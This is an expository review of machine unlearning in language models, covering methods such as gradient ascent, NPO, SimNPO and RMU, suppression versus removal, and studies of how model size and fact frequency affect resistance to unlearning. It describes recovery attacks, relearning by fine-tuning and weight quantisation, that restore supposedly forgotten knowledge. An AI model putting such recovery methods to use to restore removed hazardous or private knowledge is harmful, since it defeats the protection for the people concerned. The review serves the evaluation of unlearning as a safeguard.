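# Model size, knowledge entanglement and resistance to unlearning in language models

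## What unlearning is and how its success is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a chosen part of its training material. Early work served privacy laws that give people the right to have their personal data deleted. Researchers have since turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these can reproduce private details, copyrighted passages and information useful to someone building a weapon. Developers want to remove such material without building the model again. It is unclear whether larger models resist unlearning more or less than smaller ones. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) call the role of model size "under-explored" in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. The question is difficult partly because "resist" can mean two different things, and because the common measures of success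 can give different rankings of the same two models.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Model size is the number of parameters, so a "7B" model has seven billion. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to make the token that follows in each training text more probable. A fact has no known location among the parameters, so a developer cannot look it up and delete it like a record in a database.

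The forget set is the material a model should unlearn, and the retain set is the material on which its behaviour should stay the same. Strictly defined, the retain set is all the rest of the training data, but experimenters often use only a sample of it or general text such as Wikipedia articles. The standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, which meets the definition of unlearning automatically because its training data excluded the forget set.

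An unlearned model is compared with a retrained model, rather than simply checked for refusing to answer, because a model that never saw the forget set will still answer some questions about it correctly. It may guess well, or the same information may also appear in the retain set, a point that the position paper *Position* (2026) makes against looser uses of the word "unlearning". If the unlearned model answers correctly much less often than the retrained model would, that reflects the unlearning procedure rather than ignorance of the forget set.

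Retraining a large model is usually impractical. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, cite the scale of the data and outside auditors' lack of access to it, and adopt the weaker goal that the model should no longer memorise the forget set but should keep everything else. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, keep the stricter comparison with a retrained model. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with the help of GPT-4, and taught them to already trained models by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small body of text. Since these fictional authors appear nowhere else, an experimenter can produce a proper comparison model with little computation by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. For each question, Maini and colleagues then divide the average probability of several wrong answers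 by the probability of a reworded right one. They use a statistical test to compare the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the comparison model, and count the forgetting as good if the test detects no difference.

### The objective and the methods

Most unlearning methods continue the training of the finished model for a short while, on a new objective. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write it as the sum of two averages:

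minimise over θ: (average forget loss on the forget set) + λ × (average retain loss on the retain set)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The forget loss falls as the model stops producing the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, or as its behaviour there drifts from the original model's. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts. If λ is zero, the objective has no term to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge, and if λ is very high, the model hardly changes. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

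**Gradient ascent** is the oldest and simplest choice. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, on the theory that this roughly reverses the original learning. But log p has no lower bound, so an answer that the model has already lost keeps producing full-size updates, and the model drifts until it writes gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). Experimenters therefore often add a retain loss that penalizes the KL divergence between the original and current models' next-token probabilities on retain-set text. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

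**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** puts a floor under the forget loss. It comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and it keeps only the worse half of each pair, with the forget-set answer in that role. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the answer, the loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

which cannot fall below zero. The constant β controls how quickly the pressure eases. Each update equals the gradient-ascent update times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as p falls: with β at 1, an answer that has dropped to a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

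**SimNPO** drops p₀ from the NPO loss and corrects for answer length instead. NPO lowers the probability of every answer relative to its starting value, p₀. Fan and colleagues argue that it therefore puts too much weight on answers the original model barely knew and too little on those it had memorized. The usual SimNPO loss is (2/β) × log(1 + p^(β/n)), where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Using p₀ also affects comparisons between model sizes, because if a larger model starts with a higher p₀, the same ratio p/p₀ leaves it with a higher p.

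**Refusal training** teaches the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know" or a variant. The forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the refusal. It affects the old answer only indirectly, because next-token probabilities must sum to one and a more probable refusal leaves less probability for everything else.

The **Who's Harry Potter** (WHP) method trains the model on generic replacement answers. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, avoid simply penalizing correct predictions because this can harm general language ability. If the books contain the sentence "Hello. My name is Harry", a penalty on "Harry" may damage the model's grasp of "my name is" without removing its knowledge of the novels. So for each token, they combine two methods to estimate what a model never trained on the books would have predicted. They train a copy of the model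 further on the books, note which tokens become more likely, and lower those tokens' scores. They also have GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with generic substitutes ("Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy"), and record the original model's predictions on the text with these substitutions. Finally, they fine-tune the model to make the resulting generic predictions when given the original text. After "Harry Potter studies", it should continue with something like "art" instead of "magic".

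**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes a model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that it computes between input and output. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a collection of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as combining a forget loss, which pulls the representation of forget-set text towards a random direction scaled by a constant c, with a retain loss, which keeps the representation of retain-set text close to that of the original model. An early version of the WMDP method used a "novice" direction, which its designers computed by subtracting the representation of a prompt that calls the model an expert from that of one that calls it a novice. The same value of c may have a strong effect on one model but a weak effect on another whose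 representations are larger, so a variant called AdapRMU ties c to the size of the model's own representations.

### Suppression and removal

Unlearning may suppress knowledge or remove it. Suppression means that the model no longer produces the knowledge, which may remain in its weights (parameters). Removal means that nobody can recover the knowledge from the model more easily than from one that never saw the material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes acting on a model's parameters from acting on its outputs, and warns that confusing the two leads to wrong ideas about how unlearning can help with legal compliance. A filter around an unchanged model is the clearest case of suppression, but changing the parameters can have much the same effect. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains how, by dividing a model into a backbone, which builds the hidden representations,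 and a decoder, which turns them into tokens. Training can make the decoder insensitive to information that the backbone still carries.

Researchers disagree on which unlearning methods to classify as removal and which as suppression. The survey *SoK* (2025) counts gradient ascent among the methods intended to remove knowledge. *Position* classifies lowering the probability of an answer as suppression, regardless of intent. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) call gradient ascent with a KL penalty "direct suppression", but then use it as their example of a method that disrupts the representation itself. Their example of a method that only suppresses the output is WHP. These labels matter little, since a method's purpose is not evidence of its effect.

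Trying to recover the supposedly forgotten facts gives better evidence of whether they were removed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose letting an attacker fine-tune the model on some of these facts, then asking it about others that can't be guessed from the first set. If the model answers correctly, those other facts were still in its weights. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a better attack might have recovered them.

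### Harder to suppress or harder to restore

The claim that larger models are more resistant to unlearning can mean that their knowledge is harder to suppress, so they still show more of it after the same treatment. Di Gennaro and colleagues give one reason to suspect this: larger models may learn the target material more strongly in the first place. The claim can also mean that suppressed knowledge is harder to restore, so getting a large model to answer again after it has stopped takes more effort.

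A developer who wants the knowledge gone wants it to be easy to suppress and hard to restore, but an imprecise word can refer to either difficulty. Shah and colleagues, for instance, ask whether "bigger models are more robust", which could describe the knowledge or the unlearning. Neither property implies the other. A large model's knowledge might be easy both to suppress and to restore.

### Five measures

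Residual recall is the share of direct questions about the forget set that the unlearned model still answers correctly, so it indicates how far the knowledge has been suppressed. Recovery gain is the rise in recall, in percentage points, when someone tries to bring the knowledge back by rewording the questions or training the model further. Relative recovery is the recovery gain divided by the residual recall. Relearning cost is the amount of data, or the number of training steps, needed to bring the knowledge back by further training. Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or ability that the developer meant to keep.

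Suppose that an experimenter puts 100 questions about the forget set and 100 about the retain set to a small model and a large one, with these invented results:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before unlearning | 60% | 90% |
| Residual recall | 12% | 18% |
| Recall after a recovery attempt | 24% | 30% |
| Recovery gain | 12 points | 12 points |
| Relative recovery | 1.0 | 0.67 |
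| Relearning cost (examples needed to regain nine-tenths of the starting recall) | 50 | 30 |
| Collateral damage (fall in retain-set recall) | 6 points | 6 points |

The large model has higher residual recall than the small one, 18% against 12%, only because it knew more at the start. Unlearning worked equally well on both, leaving each with exactly a fifth of its initial recall. Residual recall alone would make the large model look harder to suppress, so models of different sizes should each be compared with their own recall before unlearning. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) does this by dividing each model's scores by their initial values. Residual recall is still useful, because a person whose private details are at stake will care that the large model gives away 18% of the answers, whatever it gave away before. Multiple-choice scores also need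 correcting for guessing, because a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of four-option questions right by chance.

Relative recovery, the gain divided by the recall left after unlearning, is more misleading. Both models regained 12 points, but the small one doubled its recall while the large one added only two-thirds. The large model appears harder to restore only because it had more recall left, which makes the denominator bigger. This arithmetic tends to make a model that is hard to suppress look hard to restore. At the other extreme, a residual recall of 1% turns a five-point gain into a relative recovery of 5, and a residual recall of zero leaves the ratio undefined. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem of small denominators by stating recovered accuracy as a share of accuracy before unlearning. On the invented figures, that gives 40% for the small model and 33% for the large, a much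 narrower gap, but it also counts answers that the model never lost as recovered.

Relearning in the example suggests the opposite, since the large model needed fewer examples. It may have kept more of the old knowledge, or large models may learn any new fact from fewer examples. To find out which, an experimenter can teach the same facts to a model of the same size that never saw them. The number of examples needed also depends on what the experimenter counts as recovery and which examples the attacker has. Fan and colleagues retrain on a fifth of the forget set, chosen either at random or for its short answers, and measure the result after each pass through the data.

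These figures mean little without a measure of collateral damage, because anyone can bring residual recall down to zero by wrecking the model. Maini and colleagues check for damage at increasing distances from the forget set: other invented authors, then real authors, then general facts about the world. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, so one score near zero brings the total close to zero. In a comparison of model sizes, the damage should be about equal, as it is in the table. The same learning rate and number of steps may be a weaker intervention for one model than for another, which would make the first model seem more resistant than it is.

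How entangled a piece of knowledge is with other knowledge may also affect these measures, and "entanglement" has two meanings here. Graph entanglement is how strongly the entities named in a prompt connect in a graph built from the source text, so researchers can compute it without running the model. Shah and colleagues, for example, use a graph that links characters who appear in the same chapters. Representational entanglement is how much different kinds of knowledge share the same internal structure in a model, so measuring it requires looking inside the model. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines this kind of entanglement in a network whose workings are fully known.

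## Invented biographies in models trained from scratch

Krishnan and colleagues argue that larger models keep more of what they seem to forget. They mainly wanted to know whether facts that appear often in the training data are harder to unlearn than facts that appear rarely. To control how often each fact appeared, they invented a population of people and trained four small language models on it from scratch. The finding about size came from repeating the procedure on all four models.

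### Answering a question and completing a biography

The models share the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and have 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. Krishnan and colleagues made up 10,000 people by drawing names, birthdays, birth cities, universities, majors and employers at random from lists. They turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography, with 50 possible wordings for each sentence, and six question-answer pairs, for a total of 60,000 pairs. One of these people, Samantha Megan Deleon, was born in Benge, Washington, in 2098, studied at Brazosport College and worked for Costco Wholesale.

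Half of the people form a retain group. The rest fall into three groups of about equal size: a high-count group, whose biographies appear ten times as often in the training data; a low-count group; and a "utility" group, which the experimenters leave alone during unlearning so they can check it for damage. Training covered everyone's biography but only the retain group's questions. By the end, the models could complete biographies almost perfectly. They also scored around 80% on questions about the other three groups, which they had learned to answer from the biographies, since no such questions had appeared in training. All these scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, so a half-right answer gets partial credit.

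Suppose that Deleon belongs to the low-count group. In the first test, the model must answer which company Deleon worked for. In the second, it must continue a freshly worded biography with "Costco Wholesale" after a phrase such as "They built a career at". Completion is easier because the prompt resembles the training text and already contains the birthday, birth city, university and major, whereas the question contains only a name. Krishnan and colleagues therefore expected models to do at least as well at completion as at answering questions.

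They then unlearned one kind of fact at a time, using only questions. To unlearn the low-count group's employers, for example, they put that group's employer questions in the forget set and the retain group's in the retain set. Suppose Deleon's model now answers the employer question with the wrong company but still completes the biography with "Costco Wholesale". Each employer is drawn at random from a list of Fortune 500 companies, so the model can't infer it from the rest of the biography, and a blind guess would be right about once in 500 tries. The model must therefore still store the link between Deleon and Costco. A gap between the two tests is good evidence that unlearning suppressed the fact without removing it.

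### What changed with size

Krishnan and colleagues describe the smallest model's results in most detail. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn employers, the model's score on the forget-set questions fell well below 20%. Its answers about the utility group also got about 25% worse, while its completion of that group's biographies fell by only 10%. Scores on the retain group's questions stayed above 99%. The model therefore lost some of its general skill at answering questions from biographies, which the retain loss didn't protect for people whose questions it had never seen.

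With both gradient ascent and SimNPO, the gap between the two tests widened as the models grew. The larger models lost the answers to the forget-set questions but kept more of the corresponding biographies. These results are averages over four kinds of fact and three training runs.

Refusal training barely affected biography completion, which never fell below 98% in the smallest model and was also preserved in the larger ones. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models memorised "I don't know" as a response to the questions, since the phrase had never occurred in their training data. So even a model with twenty million parameters can show a wide gap if the method changes only how the model responds to questions.

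Small and large models began with nearly the same scores, about 99% on biographies and 80% on unseen questions, so the larger models had no initial advantage. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that completely erasing information becomes harder as models grow.

The treatment, however, was not the same at every size. Krishnan and colleagues searched for settings that worked well and ended up with these:

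| Model size | Learning rate | Weight on the retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20M and 50M | 0.0002 | 20 |
| 124M and 210M | 0.00008 | 25 |

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was two and a half times lower for the two larger models, with the same number of passes through the data. This was still enough to remove the answers. But smaller updates and a more heavily weighted retain loss would probably do less harm to everything outside the forget set, including the biographies, whatever the size of the model. Only the comparisons within each pair, 20M against 50M and 124M against 210M, hold these settings fixed. All four models are also very small by current standards.

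One way to look for this effect is to compare how much each model lost of the forgotten people's biographies and of the utility group's. Milder treatment would be a likely explanation if the larger models retained both groups better than the smaller ones did, but a less convincing one if the models differed only on the forgotten people.

### Whether anyone tried to erase the biographies

A more serious objection is that models may keep the biographies without those biographies being harder to erase. Krishnan and colleagues never put the biographies in the forget set. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the answer to "Which company did Samantha Megan Deleon work for?" and on nothing else about Deleon. No part of the objective rewarded losing the sentence about Costco, so keeping it was consistent with the objective.

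Unlearning is usually judged by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. Here the forget-set questions had never appeared in training, so retraining without them would reproduce the original model, which scores about 80% on them. If the goal is instead to remove the fact that Deleon worked for Costco, the proper comparison is a model trained on biographies that leave out the employer, which would fail both tests. Getting close to that model would mean unlearning the biographies too, and the experiment doesn't show how models of different sizes would respond to that.

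The size result may therefore show that unlearning is narrower in larger models. When a small model loses Deleon's biography after training on the question alone, the loss is a side effect. It is welcome here because the biography states the unwanted fact, but the same imprecision could damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

Unlearning is often narrow even in studies that don't vary model size. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports high error rates on the questions used for unlearning but far lower ones on reworded versions with the same meaning. Models also made more errors on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. Unlearning can also weaken across languages. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), unlearning a single fact in the one-billion-parameter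 Llama-3.2-1B had about half as much effect in languages with similar words, and only a weak effect in Russian and Portuguese.

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this problem form-dependent bias and offers a benchmark for it. The benchmark targets 200 well-known people and tests a model's knowledge of them with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, multiple-choice questions and questions designed to draw out tokens that the unlearning examples didn't cover. Krishnan and colleagues do a smaller version of the same check with their two tests, and have the advantage of knowing exactly which text the model learned each fact from.

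Their reading still has some merit. A developer asked to delete the name of someone's employer from a model seldom has a list of every sentence from which the model learned it, and will probably work from a handful of questions. If the effect of those questions spreads less in a large model, the developer has to gather more examples in more forms to get the same result. The knowledge would then be harder to suppress in practice, even if a forget set that included the biographies would remove it equally well at every size. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter could add biographies to the forget set in stages and record how many each model needs.

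### How often a fact appears

In this experiment, the evidence that frequency matters is firmer than the evidence about size. In the smallest model, gradient ascent lowered question scores by similar amounts for the high-count and low-count groups, but the model kept about 20% more of its biography completion for the high-count group. The difference was in the same direction at all four sizes, with both gradient ascent and SimNPO. Refusal training again produced no difference between the groups, because it did not affect either group's biographies.

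However, the ten copies of a high-count biography used different wordings, so those people's details appeared in the training data both more often and in more ways. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) examines whether paraphrases in the training data affect later unlearning, and cites earlier findings that they help a model absorb knowledge more robustly. An experiment that repeated one wording ten times would show how much of the high-count group's advantage came from repetition alone.

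Krishnan and colleagues next looked for the frequency effect in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters and public training data. They collected questions about capital cities, book authors, and various facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often the two names, such as "China" and "Beijing", occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the training data. They then unlearned either 100 frequent facts or 100 rare ones, using facts of medium frequency as the retain set. This experiment used only one model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

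| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed facts | 226 | 185,913 |

"Rare" here means rare relative to other facts of the same kind. Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba, counts as rare even though it appears alongside its country's name 44,341 times, twice as often as the median frequent book appears alongside its author. The experiment can show that frequency matters within a kind of fact, but it gives no threshold above which a fact becomes hard to unlearn.

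Krishnan and colleagues tested OLMo-7B with reworded questions and with a true-or-false test, which showed the model each question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". Scores fell further for rare facts than for frequent ones on both tests. For some frequent facts, the model stopped giving the answer when asked but still scored at least 99% on the true-or-false test. This is the same kind of gap as the one between answering and completing, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The true-or-false scores need some caution, because a model biased towards "True" would score well when every answer shown is correct. That bias could explain the difference between rare and frequent facts only if it also varied with frequency.

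How answers are scored can change the result even when the questions stay the same. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes models that regained their original multiple-choice accuracy after further training when they were scored on which answer letter they gave the highest probability. Their accuracy didn't recover in the same way when the score was based on the probability of the answer's text. Measures of collateral damage in OLMo-7B also gave different results. Question answering on unrelated topics got worse, but two multiple-choice tests of general ability, on which Krishnan and colleagues scored probabilities, showed no decline.

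### Popular and rare facts in later work

Later work has produced a less tidy picture of frequency. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, used 11,600 questions about real people, places and works, and ranked them by how many visits the subject's Wikipedia page receives. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters on all the questions, then unlearned either the most or the least popular tenth. They conclude that popular facts are harder to unlearn and that the effect grows with model size. Their figures for the 8B model give only partial support to the first of these claims. Each figure below is the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduced, and gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss added:

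| Method | Rare facts | Retain set after unlearning rare facts | Popular facts | Retain set after unlearning popular facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Gradient ascent and NPO suppressed popular facts much more than rare ones. Popular facts were harder to suppress only with gradient difference and RMU. When 15% of the questions were unlearned with gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate tested, the score on popular facts fell to 0.50 and the score on rare ones only to 0.94, although Borisiuk and colleagues write that popular facts need more aggressive settings.

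A better argument for their view is that forgetting popular facts did more damage to the retain set. With gradient ascent, the retain score fell by 0.72 points per point of forgetting for popular facts and 0.36 for rare ones. With NPO, though, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.26. Damage may also grow faster than forgetting, in which case some of the extra damage under gradient ascent came from lowering scores on popular facts further. Google's Gemma 7B fits the headline claim better, because gradient ascent lowered its score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25 but on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85.

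The second claim, that the popularity effect grows with size, lacks a baseline because the 1B and 3B models scored only 0.16 and 0.21 on the rare facts even after fine-tuning, which left little to unlearn. Borisiuk and colleagues acknowledge this and call 8B the smallest size at which their comparison is meaningful. Popular facts allow a rough comparison, because all three models had learned a fair number of them, and the share of the starting score that survived unlearning did not rise steadily with size under either method. Gradient ascent left the 1B, 3B and 8B models with 22%, 11% and 19% of their starting scores, while NPO left them with 28%, 66% and 41%.

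The source of the knowledge may explain some of the disagreement. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) kept only facts that Llama 3.1 8B could already recall, and compared the original model with a copy fine-tuned on those facts. They then unlearned popular or rare facts about cities. After unlearning, the original model's word-overlap score on popular facts rose from 0.77 to about 0.92, which they interpret as accidental relearning. But the answers' factual accuracy, as graded by another language model, fell from 0.92 to about 0.80. The unlearned model may have phrased its answers more like the reference answers while getting slightly fewer of them right.

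On the accuracy grades, popularity had opposite effects in the two versions of the model. The original lost 10 to 12 points on popular facts and 22 to 24 on rare ones, as the work on OLMo-7B would suggest. The fine-tuned copy lost about 60 points on popular facts and 20 to 27 on rare ones. The fine-tuned copy's pattern matches the gradient ascent and NPO results in the table, which also come from a fine-tuned Llama model. Fine-tuning may give popular facts a second recall route that is easier to suppress, but popular facts in Gemma 7B resisted unlearning even after fine-tuning.

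Rarity doesn't always protect the people whose data a developer wants to remove. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual practice of choosing the forget set at random can hide the risk to people from groups that are scarce in the data. Belonging to such a group is different from having a biography that appears once instead of ten times. Krishnan and colleagues drew everyone's details from the same lists, so the people whose biographies appear less often are no more unusual than the rest. Popularity may also bring connections to other facts, and how those connections affect unlearning is a separate question.

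The two later benchmarks are relevant to Krishnan and colleagues' claim about frequency, but neither compares question answering with text completion at several model sizes. The finding that the gap between the two widens in larger models therefore still lacks an independent test.

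## Model sizes compared within one family

Early evidence on model size concerned the damage unlearning does to a model rather than the model's resistance to it. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied gradient ascent to three GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Their forget sets consisted of 200-token passages from the models' pretraining data, the large body of text a model first learns from. They counted a passage as forgotten once a model reproduced it no better than it reproduced unseen text on average. They report that the larger models forgot passages with little or no loss of general ability. Some runs improved a model. The biggest gains on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, were 8, 10 and 8 points from the smallest model to the largest, which shows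 no trend with size.

Few researchers have directly studied how model size affects unlearning. Most comparisons since Jang and colleagues use invented people. The experimenter trains a model on information about these people, then tries to make the model unlearn it.

The GPT-Neo models are a family that shares a design and training data and differs mainly in size. Comparing models within a family rules out some other explanations for a difference between them. They usually split text into the same tokens, so an answer is equally long for all of them, and no model has an advantage from different training data. Between families, such differences can easily outweigh the effect of size. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) applied one unlearning method to two vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Afterward, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B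 could still answer 26% and 20%, respectively, of questions about the personal details of the people to be forgotten. But LLaVA also answered 94% of such questions about everyone else, while Qwen answered only 63%. Because the models come from different families, this 31-point gap in collateral damage can't be attributed simply to Qwen's extra billion parameters.

Comparing models within one family doesn't control for differences in what they know at the start or in how strongly the same training settings affect them.

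### Qwen2.5 models and invented authors

Di Gennaro and colleagues compared models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They fine-tuned each model on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then applied unlearning to the benchmark's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 of those authors.

TOFU suits this purpose because its authors are fictitious, so no model can have been trained on text about them beforehand. Maini and colleagues designed it to resemble the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. In a trial run, GPT-4 generated the authors' details without constraints. Most of the authors were born in the 1970s, with 1975 especially common, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". Patterns like these would let a model guess answers it had never learned,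 and a larger model might guess better. For the final version, Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and drew words for the book titles from a catalogue of real books. They also require that the computation needed for unlearning grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out retraining.

The size study uses two unlearning methods, SimNPO and Di Gennaro and colleagues' own margin self-correction (MASC), which stops training automatically. For each token of a forget-set answer, MASC calculates the token's probability relative to the ten most likely alternatives, ignoring all other tokens. The token counts as dominant if it has more than 70% of the probability among these eleven. The forget loss pushes down only the tokens that are above this limit or just below it, and a KL penalty protects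 the retain set. MASC periodically checks between 8 and 16 forget-set answers and ends training once their average share of dominant tokens has fallen far enough. In the main TOFU experiments, which used the 7B version of Llama 2, the limit was 47.5%.

The rule limits the probability of word-for-word recall. A token's probability among all possible tokens can't be higher than its probability among the eleven. So if 11 tokens of a 20-token answer each have a probability of 70% or less, the probability of the whole answer is at most 0.7^11, or about 2%. This limit doesn't apply to the same fact stated in other words.

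The stopping rule also affects what the size comparison can show. If every model trains until it meets the same condition, similar residual recall follows partly from the design. The number of training steps before MASC stops would show which models are harder to make forget. Di Gennaro and colleagues give that number for Llama 2, about 80 steps on average, but not for the four Qwen models.

SimNPO has no such rule, so its results are better evidence about resistance. But its loss flattens as the answer's per-token probability falls, regardless of the initial probability. This may also move models of different sizes towards a similar probability.

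### Recall before and after unlearning

Di Gennaro and colleagues measured recall as word overlap with the correct answer, first on the original questions and then on reworded ones. They fitted a power law to the scores:

score = C × N^α

N is the number of parameters in billions, and the exponent α sets how fast the score rises with size. After fine-tuning and before unlearning, α was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the reworded ones. Doubling a model's size therefore raised the score by about 20% on the original questions and about 8% on the reworded ones. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that size strengthens exact recall more than it strengthens knowledge that survives rewording. Scores on the original questions were already close to their maximum at 7B, so they can't keep rising at this rate for long as models grow.

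Some of this growth reflects fluency rather than learning about the authors. Before fine-tuning, the 0.5B model scored 0.20 on the original questions and the 7B model scored 0.43, although neither had been trained on any text about the authors. A fluent answer to a question about a novelist will share some words with the correct answer by chance. Di Gennaro and colleagues fitted their curve to the scores after fine-tuning rather than to the gains over these starting values, so the exponents reflect both memorisation and fluency.

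After unlearning, the trend in recall disappeared. The last two columns of this table follow from the fitted curves:

| Method and measure | α | R² | Score at 0.5B | Score at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, original questions | −0.004 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SimNPO, reworded questions | 0.019 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO, utility | 0.149 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| MASC, original questions | 0.018 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
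| MASC, reworded questions | −0.041 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| MASC, utility | 0.157 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Residual recall was about the same at every model size, but utility, TOFU's combined score for everything the model should keep, rose by half as size increased. Di Gennaro and colleagues infer that larger models forget about as much as smaller ones and retain more of their other knowledge.

R² is the share of the variation in the (logarithmic) scores that the curve accounts for. A flat line would produce the low values seen for recall, because it leaves little variation to account for. But the evidence that the lines are flat is weak, because each curve is fitted to only four points, and Di Gennaro and colleagues average over repeated runs without giving the number of runs or any margin of error for the size study. In the main experiments on Llama 2, MASC's word-overlap score had a standard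 deviation of 0.14 between runs, about seven times the difference between the 0.5B and 7B models in the table. That much variation could obscure a modest effect of size. The evidence for a flat line is stronger for SimNPO, whose standard deviation was only 0.006.

The scores may also be flat because all the models had fallen to the level of a model that never learned the forget set. A copy of Llama 2 that Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned without the forget set scored 0.40, the same as the Qwen models after unlearning. If such a model would score 0.40 at every size, the larger Qwen models kept nothing extra that this test could detect. Checking this would require comparing each Qwen model with one of the same size that learned only the other authors, and the size study has no such models. The small Qwen model started from a much lower score than the large one. If it would also score lower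 after learning only the other authors, equal scores after unlearning would mean that the small model had kept more.

Reaching that level of word overlap doesn't mean the knowledge has been removed either. On Llama 2, TOFU's statistical test still easily distinguished the unlearned models from one never trained on the forget set, with average p-values of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for MASC and 5 × 10⁻²⁴ for SimNPO.

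Utility clearly rises with model size, but the cause is uncertain. Because the score includes questions about the real world, a larger model would probably score higher even before unlearning, and Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report those starting scores by size. The 7B model may have lost less utility than the 0.5B model, or it may have started with more. The combined score can also rise despite damage to retained knowledge. On Llama 2, MASC raised it from 0.63 to 0.67, yet word overlap on the retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.90 and the average probability of their correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.83, so the improvement must have come from the real-world questions.

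These results don't confirm Krishnan and colleagues' finding that larger models lose the answers but keep more of the underlying facts. After unlearning, Qwen models of every size scored no better on reworded questions than on the original ones. But reworded questions keep the question format and are much closer to the forget set than the biographies that Krishnan and colleagues used. A similar test for the Qwen models would have them continue a passage about an author who appeared in their training data only in question-and-answer form.

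In the size study, Di Gennaro and colleagues did not test whether further training could recover the unlearned authors. Their only recovery test, run at one model size, was to round the weights to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. In a 7B model that had learned the Harry Potter books, SimNPO reduced the word-for-word recall score to 0 out of 100, but rounding the weights raised it to 71. After MASC, the score stayed below 1 with rounding. SimNPO, one of the two methods for which recall stayed about the same across model sizes, can therefore leave the text in the weights, and nobody has checked whether it leaves more in larger models.

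The study also leaves out knowledge from pretraining. Training on 4,000 questions for a few passes may store facts less firmly, or in fewer places, than pretraining on years of web text that mentions them in many contexts. In this section, only Jang and colleagues tested unlearning on pretraining text, and their largest model was less than half the size of the largest Qwen model here.

### Vision-language models of two sizes

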